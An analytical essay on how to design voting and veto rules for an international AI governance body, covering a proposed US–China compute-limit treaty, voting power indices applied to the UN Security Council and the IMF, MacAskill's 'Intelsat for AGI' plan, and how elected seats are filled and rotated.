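An Executive Council of the United States and China would run the agreement and could admit other members later. It would act by consensus, so a proposal would fail if the two disagreed. A technical body under a Director-General would track chips, monitor data centres and propose changes to the rules, but either Council member could veto its decisions.

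The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit somewhat below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Larger clusters would have to be in declared, monitored facilities.

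| Measure | Who must agree | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to the computing limits, the size of monitored clusters or the research bans | Nobody at first; the Director-General acts alone | Takes effect at once and lapses after 30 days |
| Training run between the two thresholds | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing and on site | The run may not start |
| Pause of a monitored run that shows worrying abilities | The technical body, subject to either state's veto | The run continues |
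| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Both Council members | No inspection |
| Finding that a state broke the agreement | Both Council members | No finding |
| Sabotage, seizure or military strikes to stop a superintelligence project | Nobody beforehand | The action goes ahead and the Council reviews it afterwards |

The draft therefore sets different defaults for different decisions. Training in the monitored band is forbidden unless licensed, and inspectors can visit undeclared sites only if both states agree. Owners must power off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties and denial for sales to states outside the agreement.

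#### The reasons for the design

Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China must both agree to any workable arrangement, and that rules are easier to update when fewer governments have to consent. They assume the two would not trust each other or an international agency. Each would run its own verification, and the technical body would have to give both all its information unfiltered. Abecassis compares the plan to a defensive coalition of former rivals facing an urgent common threat.

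The power to make urgent changes is meant to keep the rules up to date with the technology. The authors estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a limit left unchanged for four years would permit models as capable as those that needed 81 times as much computing when the limit was set. The research bans are meant to slow this trend, but the authors expect some progress despite them.

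This makes the thirty-day lapse a weakness. A Council member that wants looser limits doesn't need a vote, because it can let an emergency tightening expire and wait for better methods to weaken the limit that remains. Drafters could reverse the default here too, so that the limit falls on a fixed schedule unless both members agree to keep it unchanged.

#### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that neither government would sign. The paper accepts that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, but argues that this would change if leaders understood the danger. It suggests starting with a joint declaration, advance notice of large training runs and secure communication channels. The hotline that the White House has since set up with China is one such early step, but nothing suggests that either government is considering a halt.

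The authors argue against delaying a pause because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. More chips also spread around the world during the delay. This is a good argument for requiring permission before large runs, but it is less clear that the threshold should be so low. The authors describe their own numbers as guesses.

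Another objection is that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. The reply is that superintelligence built by one company would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. The proposed safeguards are narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control. Multilateral control is a weaker safeguard when two governments hold all the votes and one of them is a one-party state. Other countries could join the Council's discussions only if invited.

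The proposal also considers whether a government could break out of the agreement quickly, since the chips would still exist. Destroying them would lengthen the time needed to build superintelligence, perhaps to a decade or more. The proposal rejects this option because people would lose useful AI services, and it expresses optimism that strong verification, backed by a willingness to enforce the agreement, would be enough.

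Their replies do not deal with a breach by one of the two Council members. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is American and its run is in a declared data centre. The run is already illegal, Chinese inspectors are on site, and China needs no vote to establish the breach. If China suspects a secret American site, it needs American consent to inspect it, and the United States could also block a finding of violation. China could still use its own intelligence agencies, impose trade sanctions or appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has another veto. The draft treats force as a last resort, but the United States could block any joint step between China's own measures and sabotage or air strikes.

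That would be dangerous between two nuclear powers. The parties would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but the Council would judge whether a strike was justified, and the state that carried it out could block a finding against itself. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for its inspections but reverses the convention's default. The institute's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, would have let a simple majority of a fifteen-member council approve an inspection. Washington and Beijing would probably find the newer draft easier to accept, but it would give each of them more protection from the other.

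### Four ways to assign the veto

| Who can block | If a leading AI state breaks the limit | If a leading AI state withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Every leading AI state | It can stop any order or finding against itself | It has the least reason to leave, but can block penalties until it has gone |
| No state | A majority can condemn it and order a halt | It may leave after losing an important vote, and the rest can respond without its consent |
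| Two leading AI states together | It needs a partner to stop the council | It may leave if it has no reliable partner |
| Any leading AI state, on named decisions only | Depends on the list; the council can act if findings of breach are not on it | It keeps a say over new rules, which gives it a reason to stay |

Giving every leading AI state a veto makes it easiest for the United States and China to join, but it leaves the body weakest when one of them breaks the rules, because that state can veto a response. Requiring licences reduces the problem, because a state that goes ahead without one is in breach without any vote. But it also lets each country delay the other's AI industry by blocking licences for reasons unrelated to safety.

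Great powers have sometimes joined bodies in which they have no veto. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which other members can outvote them. But they had already decided that chemical weapons had limited military use, and governments do not think that about frontier AI. If a majority ordered a leading AI state to stop its most important training run, the state might well ignore the order, and only the other leading AI state would have much power to enforce it.

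Requiring two vetoes to block a proposal would have changed the Security Council's record considerably. At least 211 of the 267 proposals blocked since 1946, or 79%, drew only one veto. Some members that vetoed alone would have found another to join them if they had needed to. But no other member joined Russia in vetoing the draft on its invasion of Ukraine, and Britain abstained instead of joining the American vetoes on Gaza.

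Requiring two vetoes to block a decision works less well for AI while there are only two leading states. If the United States and China had to veto together, they could protect their shared interests from everyone else, but neither could protect itself from the other and its allies. China would object to adding Britain and France as veto holders because that would help the United States find a partner. The rule would be more practical if several states with different allies had frontier developers.

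Limiting the veto to named decisions is the most promising option, provided that the list separates making a rule from applying it. Leading AI states could have a veto over new computing limits, wider inspection powers and any use of force, but not over the agenda, the inspectors' mandate, the publication of reports or a finding that a state had exceeded a limit it had already accepted. Washington and Beijing would still dislike being found in breach by a vote, but each would have agreed to the limit beforehand and could seek the same finding against the other.

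Someone has to settle disputes over which decisions on the list can be vetoed. Otherwise a state could claim that an inspection was really a new rule and veto it, much as permanent members used the double veto. The technical head could make a provisional ruling that stood unless a large majority of the council overturned it. The treaty could also impose a short, automatic halt after a finding of breach and allow a veto only on extending it. This would not stop a determined government, but that government would have to defend its veto to the other states with the inspectors' report already public.

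A leading AI state can also escape the council by withdrawing, whatever the voting rule. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions over its nuclear programme until after its first nuclear test, in October 2006. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to place its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under approved control or make them permanently inoperable. If it later pursued superintelligence, other states could still use force to stop it.

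Those terms are strict, but under the draft the departing state keeps its Council vote during the notice period. The United States could announce its withdrawal and then block any decision on where its chips should go. A treaty could suspend a state's vote and its training licences as soon as it gives notice, so that a deadlock works against the departing state. The remaining members would still need a way to make that state comply.

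The paper mentions several technical ways to do that. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Governments could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. This kind of hardware would physically enforce the default, because a withdrawing state's chips would stop working if the other states did nothing. The paper cites an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and governments would still have to replace or modify the chips already in use. A switch that can disable a country's AI systems would also be an obvious target for sabotage, so military planners in both countries would probably resist it.

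## Calculate how much power each seat carries

A state's share of the votes in an international body can be a poor guide to its power. In the council of the European Economic Community after 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Community's executive needed twelve votes. Any combination of the other five members' votes added up to an even number, so it never came to exactly eleven, and Luxembourg's vote never decided whether a proposal reached twelve. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calls this probably the most famous case of a country with votes but no influence.

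Before anyone signs, drafters can find such problems by calculating each member's voting power index, which measures how often that member's vote decides the outcome. The calculation needs only the voting rule, so it works for a body that does not exist yet.

### How the index works

Game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the most widely used index of voting power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They warned that a voting system's mathematics can hide a bias its designers did not intend.

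The Shapley–Shubik method assumes that members join the "yes" side one at a time, in a random order. The member whose vote first gives that side enough votes to win is "pivotal". A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Each order has exactly one pivotal member, so the members' indices add up to 1, or 100%.

LibreTexts' *Calculating Power*, a chapter of an online mathematics textbook, uses a committee whose four members have 6, 4, 3 and 2 votes and need 8 to win. If the member with 3 votes joins first, then the member with 4, then the member with 2, the running total goes from 3 to 7 to 9, so the member with the fewest votes is pivotal. Across all 24 orders, the largest member is pivotal in 12 and each of the others in 4. The members with 4, 3 and 2 votes therefore have equal power, about 17% each, because each needs either the largest member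 or both of the others to win.

### The Security Council before and after 1965

Until 1965 the Security Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. An elected member was pivotal only if it joined in seventh place, with the five permanent members and one other elected member already in the group. The calculation has three steps:

1. The chance of joining in seventh place is 1 in 11.
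2. The six members ahead could be any of 210 combinations of the other ten. Only five of those combinations include all the permanent members.
3. Multiplying 1/11 by 5/210 gives 1/462, or 0.216%.

The six elected members together had 1.30% of the power. The permanent members shared the other 98.70%, which gave each of them 19.74%.

In 1965 an amendment to the Charter added four elected seats and raised the requirement to nine votes. To cast the deciding vote, an elected member now has to join ninth, with all five permanent members among the eight ahead of it. The chance of joining ninth is 1 in 15, and 84 of the 3,003 possible combinations of eight earlier members include all five permanent members. Multiplying these probabilities gives each elected member 0.186% of the power, which leaves 19.63% for each permanent member. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*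 points out that a permanent member used to have about 91 times the power of an elected one and now has about 105 times.

The four extra seats raised the elected members' total share of power only from 1.30% to 1.86%. The last three rows of the table below apply the same method to rules the Council has never used. The right-hand column gives the share of all possible "yes" groups that could pass a decision, a measure known as the power of the body to act.

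| Rule | Each permanent member | Each elected member | All elected members | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 members, 7 votes, any permanent member can block (to 1965) | 19.74% | 0.216% | 1.30% | 2.8% |
| 15 members, 9 votes, any permanent member can block (since 1965) | 19.63% | 0.186% | 1.86% | 2.6% |
| 15 members, 12 votes, any permanent member can block | 16.92% | 1.54% | 15.4% | 0.5% |
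| 15 members, 9 votes, two permanent members needed to block | 16.83% | 1.59% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| 15 members, 9 votes, no veto | 6.67% | 6.67% | 66.7% | 30.4% |

Requiring twelve votes to pass a decision, or requiring two permanent members' vetoes to block one, would give the elected members about eight times as much power as they have now. The twelve-vote rule would make decisions much harder to pass, while the two-veto rule would make them easier to pass. States that want more influence in an AI body should therefore negotiate over the blocking rule before the number of seats.

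In these figures, an abstention counts as a "no". When permanent members abstain instead of vetoing, the elected members' votes matter more. For example, the January 2020 resolution on aid to Syria needed votes from eight of the ten elected members because four permanent members abstained.

### A second index gives a different picture

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, counts the possible winning groups in which a member is critical, meaning that the group would lose if that member left. The order in which members join doesn't matter. Under its present rules, the Security Council has 848 possible winning groups. Each permanent member is critical in all of them, and each elected member is critical in only 84. Dividing each member's count by the total for all 15 members gives a permanent member 16.7% of the voting power and an elected member 1.65%.

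The ten elected members together have 16.5% of the power on this index, compared with 1.86% on Shapley and Shubik's. The 1965 enlargement raised their total from 9.5% on this index and gave each elected seat slightly more power, whereas each seat lost power on Shapley and Shubik's. The safer conclusion is that the permanent members hold more than 80% of the power, since both indices agree on that.

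The two indices differ so much because Shapley and Shubik's gives equal weight to every size of group. The single group of all fourteen other members counts as much as all 3,003 possible groups of eight. A permanent member is always pivotal when it joins that group of fourteen, while an elected member never is. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Dennis Leech, an economist at the University of Warwick, argues that there is no obvious reason to weight groups this way. He tested both indices on shareholder votes in a large sample of British companies, using what specialists know about when a large shareholder really controls a firm. The Banzhaf index matched that evidence much better. A company with thousands of small shareholders is very different from a council of fifteen governments, so the test does not settle the matter for international bodies.

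The two indices also rest on different theories, which is another reason to use both. The Shapley–Shubik index comes from a theory of how the members of a winning group divide a prize, while the Banzhaf index measures influence over a decision whose effects nobody can divide. A vote to halt a dangerous training run is closer to the second case. If an AI body also hands out chips, profits or licences, votes on those will be closer to the first.

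### Weighted voting at the IMF

The Security Council's rules are equivalent to weighted voting, as the Mathematics Democracy Institute explains. If each permanent member had seven votes, each elected member had one, and a decision needed 39, the same groups of members could pass it. Together, the permanent members would hold 78% of the votes and, on the Shapley-Shubik index, 98% of the power.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, uses weighted voting openly. Its 191 members each have a quota, which determines how much they pay in and most of their votes. The quotas loosely follow the size of each economy, and every member also gets the same small number of basic votes. Most decisions need a majority of the votes cast, but changing the quotas needs 85% of all votes. Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index of each member of the IMF's Board of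 Governors, where all members sit, under both thresholds:

| Country | Share of votes | Index with an 85% threshold | Index with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 2.91% | 23.26% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 2.91% | 5.54% |
| China | 6.08% | 2.91% | 5.49% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 2.91% | 4.84% |
| India | 2.63% | 2.73% | 2.43% |
| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.59% | 2.05% |

On ordinary decisions the United States has much more power than its share of votes, because that share is so much larger than any other member's. On decisions that need 85%, the United States is the only country that can block anything by itself, because the other 190 members together have only 83.51% of the votes. Japan, China and Germany could block a decision together, but China, India, Russia, Brazil and South Africa could not, because they have only 14.15% between them.

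The index gives the United States, the only country with a veto, the same 2.91% as Germany. Very few groups reach 85%, and most that do only just reach it, so losing any large member makes them fail. Germany is therefore as critical as the United States in nearly all of these groups. The index alone would mislead a drafter, who should always also list which states can block a decision by themselves.

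The veto also has a drawback for the United States. Leech argues in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that the 85% rule severely limits what the IMF can do and reduces America's power to get its own policies accepted. He recommends deciding everything by simple majority and says the United States should support this if it wants more influence. That advice suits a government that wants the IMF to change, but if it mostly wants to keep existing arrangements, a veto is more useful than a larger share of the power to pass proposals.

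American policy suggests that Washington values its veto more than a larger share of votes. The United States has let its share fall over the decades as new members joined, and has paid in less as a result, but it has kept enough votes to block major decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). China's share of votes has grown far more slowly than its economy, which went from 3.6% of world output in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024. Its frustration with this is widely seen as one reason it set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. An AI body that ties votes to economic or technical strength also risks driving members to set up their own institutions if it does not keep the weights up to date.

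Changing the threshold is often easier than changing the weights, and it can have as much effect. Petróczy finds that members' power would match their share of votes most closely if the IMF required 58% or 60% of votes for a decision. At 58%, the United States would have 16.94% of the power, but only about a quarter of possible groups of members could pass a decision, compared with about half now. Changing the weights can move votes and power in opposite directions. Petróczy cites an analysis of an earlier IMF reform in which 38 countries would have lost votes but gained power.

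Amendments to the IMF's founding treaty also need the approval of three-fifths of the members, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*. With 191 members, any 77 can therefore block an amendment, even if they hold less than 5% of the votes combined. In the AI proposal below, a similar second requirement, based on the number of members, is the main protection for smaller members.

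### The weights in "Intelsat for AGI"

The Forethought plan for an international project to develop AGI is the most detailed proposal to use weighted voting for AI. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, calls it "Intelsat for AGI". Votes would follow shares in the project:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them, or just under 2% each if they split it equally.
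- Countries that agree to stop training frontier models would receive 10%.
- Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would have more than half the votes, so its voting power on these decisions would be 100% and everyone else's would be zero. MacAskill accepts this as necessary for American participation.

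Each member's power depends heavily on which decisions count as ordinary. The draft treaty in the plan's appendix requires members to get the project's approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the project could change that limit. The appendix's list of major decisions includes neither approving a run nor changing the limit. Unless the drafters added them, the United States could decide by itself whether a British or Japanese company may train a large model.

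Reducing the American share to 49% would still leave the United States with most of the voting power. If the other three points went to non-founders voting as a bloc, the United States could win a vote with the support of any one of the other founders. Its Shapley–Shubik index would be 80%, and the bloc and each of the other founders would have 2.2%. The other founders should still ask for the change, because the United States would then have to persuade somebody.

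#### Major decisions

Major decisions include what values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. This has several consequences:

- The United States can block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes.
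- Any four of the other founders can also block one, although they might hold only 7.5% of the votes.
- All nine founders together have 67%, so they can pass any major decision without anyone else's vote.

Non-founders' votes can change the outcome only when the founders disagree. If one founder with an average share votes no, the others need about 1.5 points from outside. If three vote no, the other six need about 5.3. Even if China bought all 23 points on sale, it could not block a decision the founders agreed on.

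To calculate the indices, suppose that the non-founders hold all the remaining 33 points and vote as one bloc. The ten voters are then the United States, the bloc and the eight other founders. Since those eight are interchangeable, only the positions of the United States and the bloc in the joining order matter, and there are 90 possible pairs of positions. The United States is pivotal in 31 of them, the bloc in 21, and one of the eight other founders in the remaining 38.

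| Member | Share of votes | Index with the founders' condition | Index without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| Non-founders as one bloc | 33% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| Each of the other eight founders | about 1.9% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

With the founders' condition, the eight smaller founders together have 42% of the power with 15% of the votes. Without it, they have 9% of the power, because the United States and the bloc can then pass a decision without any of them. With the condition, the Banzhaf index gives the United States 19.8%, the bloc 19.4% and each other founder 7.6%. The American lead is much smaller on this index, but on both indices the smaller founders' share of the power is far larger than their share of the votes.

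The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If governments adopted it as written, the smaller founders would lose most of their power over the decisions that MacAskill considers most important.

#### The problem with shares that carry no votes

Companies could buy shares in the project but not vote. The proposal doesn't specify whether "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all shares or of voting shares. If only voting shares count, each share sold to a company raises everyone else's percentage of the vote. If companies held 22 of the 23 points on sale, 78 voting points would remain, and the American 52 would be exactly two-thirds of them.

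Under the main version of the plan, the United States would still need the support of five other founders. Under the appendix treaty, it could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. If the 10% set aside for cooperating countries carried no votes, this would take fewer company purchases, and the United States would reach two-thirds of the votes once companies had bought 12 percentage points. The proposal is unclear on whether that 10% carries votes, since it limits the governing board to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

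This could easily happen. Under the plan in the appendix, companies worth more than a trillion dollars would be invited to join, and most companies of that size are American. MacAskill wants them to take part because they could bring in more capital and make the plan more acceptable to the private sector. They would have plenty of money to buy the shares, which many governments would struggle to afford.

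Suppose instead that two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares, that companies have bought all 23 points and that the reserved 10% carries no votes. Only the founders' 67 points could then be cast, and a major decision would need nearly all of them, so New Zealand could block it alone. The ambiguous clause could therefore give the United States sole control or give each of its smallest partners a veto, depending on who bought the shares.

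Drafters could avoid this by fixing the American share of the vote at 52% however many shares companies buy, specifying whether the reserved shares carry votes, and writing the founders' condition into the treaty. For disputes over which decisions are major, they could adapt the later rules of the original Intelsat. Under those rules, the chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive unless two-thirds of the board overruled him, according to Forethought's overview of voting structures.

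### What the indices miss

Power indices assume that every combination of members, or every order in which they join, is equally likely, but real governments have allies and rivals. In MacAskill's plan, any four founders other than the United States can block a decision. But if the five members of the Five Eyes alliance always voted together, they would need only one more founder to meet the founders' condition, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block a decision only if all four withheld their support.

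Researchers have tried to add preferences to the calculation. The Shapley–Owen index places each member at a point on a map of policy positions and measures how likely that member is to determine the final proposal's position. Godfrey applied it to the Security Council, the IMF and the World Bank. To use it, the drafters of a new AI body would have to guess members' positions years in advance, and those positions might change with each new model. An index based only on the rules is cruder, but it doesn't become outdated when a government changes.

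The indices also leave out control of the agenda. The presidency of the Security Council rotates among its members, and the president has some say over what is discussed and the order in which amendments come to a vote (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006, *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*). Leech noticed something similar in companies, where large shareholders often get their way through informal contact with managers long before the annual meeting. In MacAskill's project, a contracted company would build the models and know the most about them, so it might narrow the choices before the governments on the board vote on deployment.

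Some of the power in that project wouldn't come from votes. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. A founder with under 2% of the votes could have a great deal of influence if it could shut down the data centres, but a voting power index doesn't measure any of this.

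The indices differ most from the Security Council's actual record in how often members agree. If the fifteen members voted by tossing coins, the Council would pass 2.6% of the drafts put to a vote, but it passed 89% between 1946 and 2015. Sponsors negotiate before the vote and usually want more than the nine votes they need, because a target government finds a unanimous resolution harder to dismiss. The IMF's executive board, which handles daily business, also looks for consensus and rarely takes formal votes. An index gives no value to votes beyond the number needed to win, so it understates what a small member can get in return for its support.

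Kuziemko and Werker mention the tiny index figures for elected members as a reason to doubt that anyone would buy their votes. Yet governments run expensive campaigns to win an elected seat, which they would hardly do if it carried only the 0.19% of power that Shapley and Shubik's method gives it.

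## Design the rotating seats

Because a Security Council resolution needs nine votes, seven elected members can defeat a draft that all five permanent members support. Elected members have rarely used this power as a bloc, but a few of them have kept important drafts from reaching nine votes. For their 2003 draft on Iraq, the United States and Britain needed five of the six undecided elected members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan), and they failed to win them after weeks of lobbying. In December 2014 Jordan proposed a resolution that would have given Israel until the end of 2017 to end its occupation of Palestinian territory. It got eight votes. Diplomats had expected Nigeria to supply the ninth, but Nigeria abstained, so the draft would have failed even without the American vote against it.

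### Influence between votes

*Elected member influence in the United Nations Security Council* (Farrall, Loiselle and colleagues, 2019) disputes the view, found in many accounts of the Council, that elected members merely fill seats. Much of what elected members achieve comes from three kinds of work that the Charter barely mentions.

Each member presides over the Council for a month at a time, in alphabetical order, so an elected member gets one or two turns in its term. The president can choose a theme for a high-level meeting. South Korea used its turn in September 2025 to hold the Council's open debate on AI.

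Elected members also chair most of the committees that oversee sanctions. A chair runs the meetings, briefs the Council and manages requests to add names to a sanctions list or remove them, as Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026) explains. The committees decide by consensus, so a chair cannot impose a decision, but an energetic one can make sanctions harder to ignore. Robert Fowler, Canada's ambassador, chaired the committee on sanctions against UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, in 1999 and 2000. He toured the region and persuaded the Council to appoint a panel of experts. The panel's report named the sitting presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso among those who had helped UNITA evade the sanctions.

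The third kind of work is drafting. Each subject has a lead member, known as the "penholder", who writes the first text. France, Britain and the United States have traditionally held this role. According to the International Institute for Peace's *Beyond Great Powers* (2026), they would negotiate a draft and then pass it to the elected members, often warning that the permanent five had already agreed on it. Elected members have slowly taken on more of the drafting. In 2026 Denmark led on humanitarian aid to Syria, Bahrain led on regional resolutions, working closely with its Gulf neighbours, and Panama shared the role on Haiti with the United States.

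Elected members have carried several significant resolutions of their own:

| Resolution | Drafted or sponsored by | Vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2165 (July 2014), aid convoys into Syria without the government's consent | Australia, Jordan, Luxembourg | 15–0 | UN convoys used the border crossings for years |
| 2286 (May 2016), protection of hospitals and medical staff in war | Egypt, Japan, New Zealand, Spain, Uruguay | 15–0 | Attacks on hospitals continued |
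| 2334 (December 2016), against Israeli settlements | Malaysia, New Zealand, Senegal, Venezuela | 14–0, United States abstaining | Israel kept building |
| 2728 (March 2024), ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan | All ten elected members | 14–0, United States abstaining | Fighting continued |

Egypt drafted the settlements resolution on behalf of the Arab Group but withdrew it under pressure from Israel and President-elect Donald Trump. Four other elected members, each from a different regional group, brought it to a vote the next day. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, cites the episode as an example of their growing assertiveness.

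Of the four resolutions, only the one on Syrian aid clearly changed what happened on the ground. It was also the only one that gave UN staff a job they could do themselves, while the others told governments or armed groups to behave differently. Even the aid operation depended on the permanent members. In January 2020 all ten elected members voted to renew it, but only after Russia had forced a cut from four border crossings to two.

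CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, argues in *UN Security Council* (CIVICUS Lens) that new elected members do not change the Council's structural problem, because vetoes still block action on major crises. This is true of Ukraine, but it matters less for work that no permanent member cares enough to veto, which is much of what a technical AI body would do.

### Why the fifteenth vote has value

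Sponsors usually want far more than nine votes, which gives each elected member bargaining power. Christoph Mikulaschek, a political scientist at Harvard, examined the resulting arrangements in his dissertation, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *The United Nations Security Council & The Enforcement of International Law*, and calls them informal power-sharing. The permanent members give elected members more influence over decisions than their votes would require. In return, they get broad support, which gives the decisions more weight outside the Council.

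Mikulaschek also tested whether unanimity matters to the public. In two survey experiments, he presented a national sample of Americans with a US military intervention that the Council had approved. Support for the intervention was six to ten percentage points higher when the approval was unanimous than when some members had dissented. He argues that the public responds this way because most people know little about foreign policy and take their cue from whether informed people agree. Dreher and colleagues use the higher support for unanimous decisions to explain why Washington cares about every vote.

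A president who needs Congress to back a war might concede a fair amount for ten more points of public support. But the experiments describe hypothetical interventions and don't measure how much influence an elected member gets for its vote. Nobody has tested whether unanimity would help a government persuade its public that a national AI company must stop a training run. It would probably help somewhat, since few voters can judge the technical case themselves.

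Rotating seats may also make a body more popular in the countries that take a turn. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse (2024), in *A Seat at the Table*, argue that people view the UN more favourably when their country joins the Council, partly because they prefer organisations in which their country has influence.

### How states win a seat

The regional groups settle most contests before the General Assembly votes. Their habits differ a great deal.

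| Group | How it fills its seats | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Subregions take turns and the African Union endorses a candidate | Contests are rare; Kenya beat Djibouti in 2020 |
| Asia-Pacific | No fixed rotation | Six of the twenty elections before 2026 had rival candidates |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Informal agreement to avoid contests | One contest since 2006 |
| Western Europe and others | Open competition | Seven of eleven elections since 2006 had rival candidates |
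| Eastern Europe | Informal understandings | Slovenia beat Belarus in 2023 |

Africa and Asia also take turns supplying an Arab member. Security Council Report found no written record of that agreement, but an Arab state has sat on the Council continuously since 1968. The Latin American agreement followed the 2006 contest between Guatemala and Venezuela. Neither won in 47 rounds of voting, and Panama was elected as a compromise in the 48th.

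A regional endorsement does not guarantee election. Sudan had the endorsement of the Organization of African Unity in 2000 and lost to Mauritius.

Contested elections are expensive. Austria announced its bid for the 2026 election in 2011, Portugal in 2013 and Germany only in 2020, according to Euronews (2026). The Austrian Embassy in Washington's *Austrian Government Delighted with Seat on the UN Security Council* reports that Austria's foreign minister personally canvassed representatives of more than 150 countries in the last fifteen months of the campaign. Four retired politicians also travelled as unpaid envoys. The campaign cost about €10 million over its last two years, half what the government had budgeted, including nearly €7 million in voluntary payments to UN organisations (News.at's *Kandidatur für UNO-Sicherheitsrat kostete zehn Millionen* (2026)). Portugal won with 134 votes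 and Austria with 131, while Germany lost with 104, according to ABC News' *Portugal and Austria defeat Germany for seats on the UN Security Council* (2026).

Candidates may offer development aid, or promise to raise or avoid particular issues once elected. Uzonyi (2025) finds in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* that states that give more aid are more likely to win. The study covers 1960 to 2022 and compares each state's aid in one year with whether it won a seat in the next, controlling for population, wealth, democracy and the time since the state last served. The link is strong only after the Cold War. Contributing peacekeepers did not by itself improve a state's chances, although the Charter names contributions to peace as a criterion for election.

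The study's main example is Turkey, which won a seat in 2008 with 151 of 192 votes after its aid had risen quickly from 2003. Icelandic officials recalled that several governments listed what Turkey had given them and asked whether Iceland, which lost that race, could match it.

The study's main data cover only states that report giving aid, so it mostly compares donors with each other and provides little evidence about poorer candidates. It also counts every eligible donor in every year, including those that did not run, so part of the effect may come from generous donors running more often. Germany's defeat shows that money does not guarantee a seat. Germany is one of the UN's largest contributors, but Russia lobbied hard against it, Germany's foreign minister thought its support for Israel had cost it votes, and the opposition Greens pointed to cuts in its aid budget, according to DW's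 *Germany loses vote for UN Security Council seat* (2026).

An AI body that elects members by open competition should expect similar campaigning, and states that can afford it would tend to win. Taking turns within regions is cheaper and gives small states a better chance, but a region may nominate a government that obstructs inspections. Requiring a two-thirds vote of all members would help prevent this, and the treaty could also bar candidates that owe money or have refused an inspection.

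### Two years and a small staff

A two-year term leaves elected members little time to learn the Council's work. Since 2016 the General Assembly has held the elections in June, about six months before terms begin, and newly elected members may observe the Council's meetings from October. Even so, a new member can spend much of its first year learning issues that the permanent members have handled for decades. It starts its second and last year knowing that it cannot run for immediate re-election and will soon have no vote to bargain with.

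Small missions are especially disadvantaged. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a country of about 110,000 people, served in 2020 and 2021. It managed the workload partly by working with the three African members as the "A3 plus", pooling positions and statements. Merz (2023), in *Reflections on elected UN Security Council members' impact*, accepts that the permanent members have disproportionate influence but argues that coordination gives the elected members some of the continuity they lack. The Council's only enlargement, in 1965, did not change the permanent members' formal powers, yet the United States Institute of Peace credits it with giving the elected members new ways to change how the Council works. The voting power of each elected seat hardly changed, so most of that gain must have come through working practices.

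The permanent members' advantage in information is harder to overcome. In December 2002 Iraq gave the Council a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members received complete copies. The ten elected members waited more than a week for an edited version without the details that could help someone build a weapon, and Syria, one of the ten, protested. The five already had nuclear weapons, so the difference was defensible, but it meant that ten of the fifteen governments judging Iraq's honesty had not seen its full declaration.

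### Terms and re-election in an AI body

Longer terms would give members time to learn a technical subject, but fewer states would get a turn. With ten elected seats, two-year terms and 188 eligible states, equal turns would give each state a term about once every 38 years. With three-year terms, that would rise to about 56 years. In practice, turns are very unequal. Japan has served for 24 years, while Kyrgyzstan will take a seat for the first time in January 2027.

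Allowing re-election would keep experienced members on the council and give them a reason to satisfy the states that elected them. It could also create a second group of nearly permanent members. The League of Nations let its Assembly declare a few retiring Council members eligible for another term, and Poland kept its seat from 1926 to 1938. A charter could allow one re-election by a two-thirds vote, then require a gap before the state could serve again.

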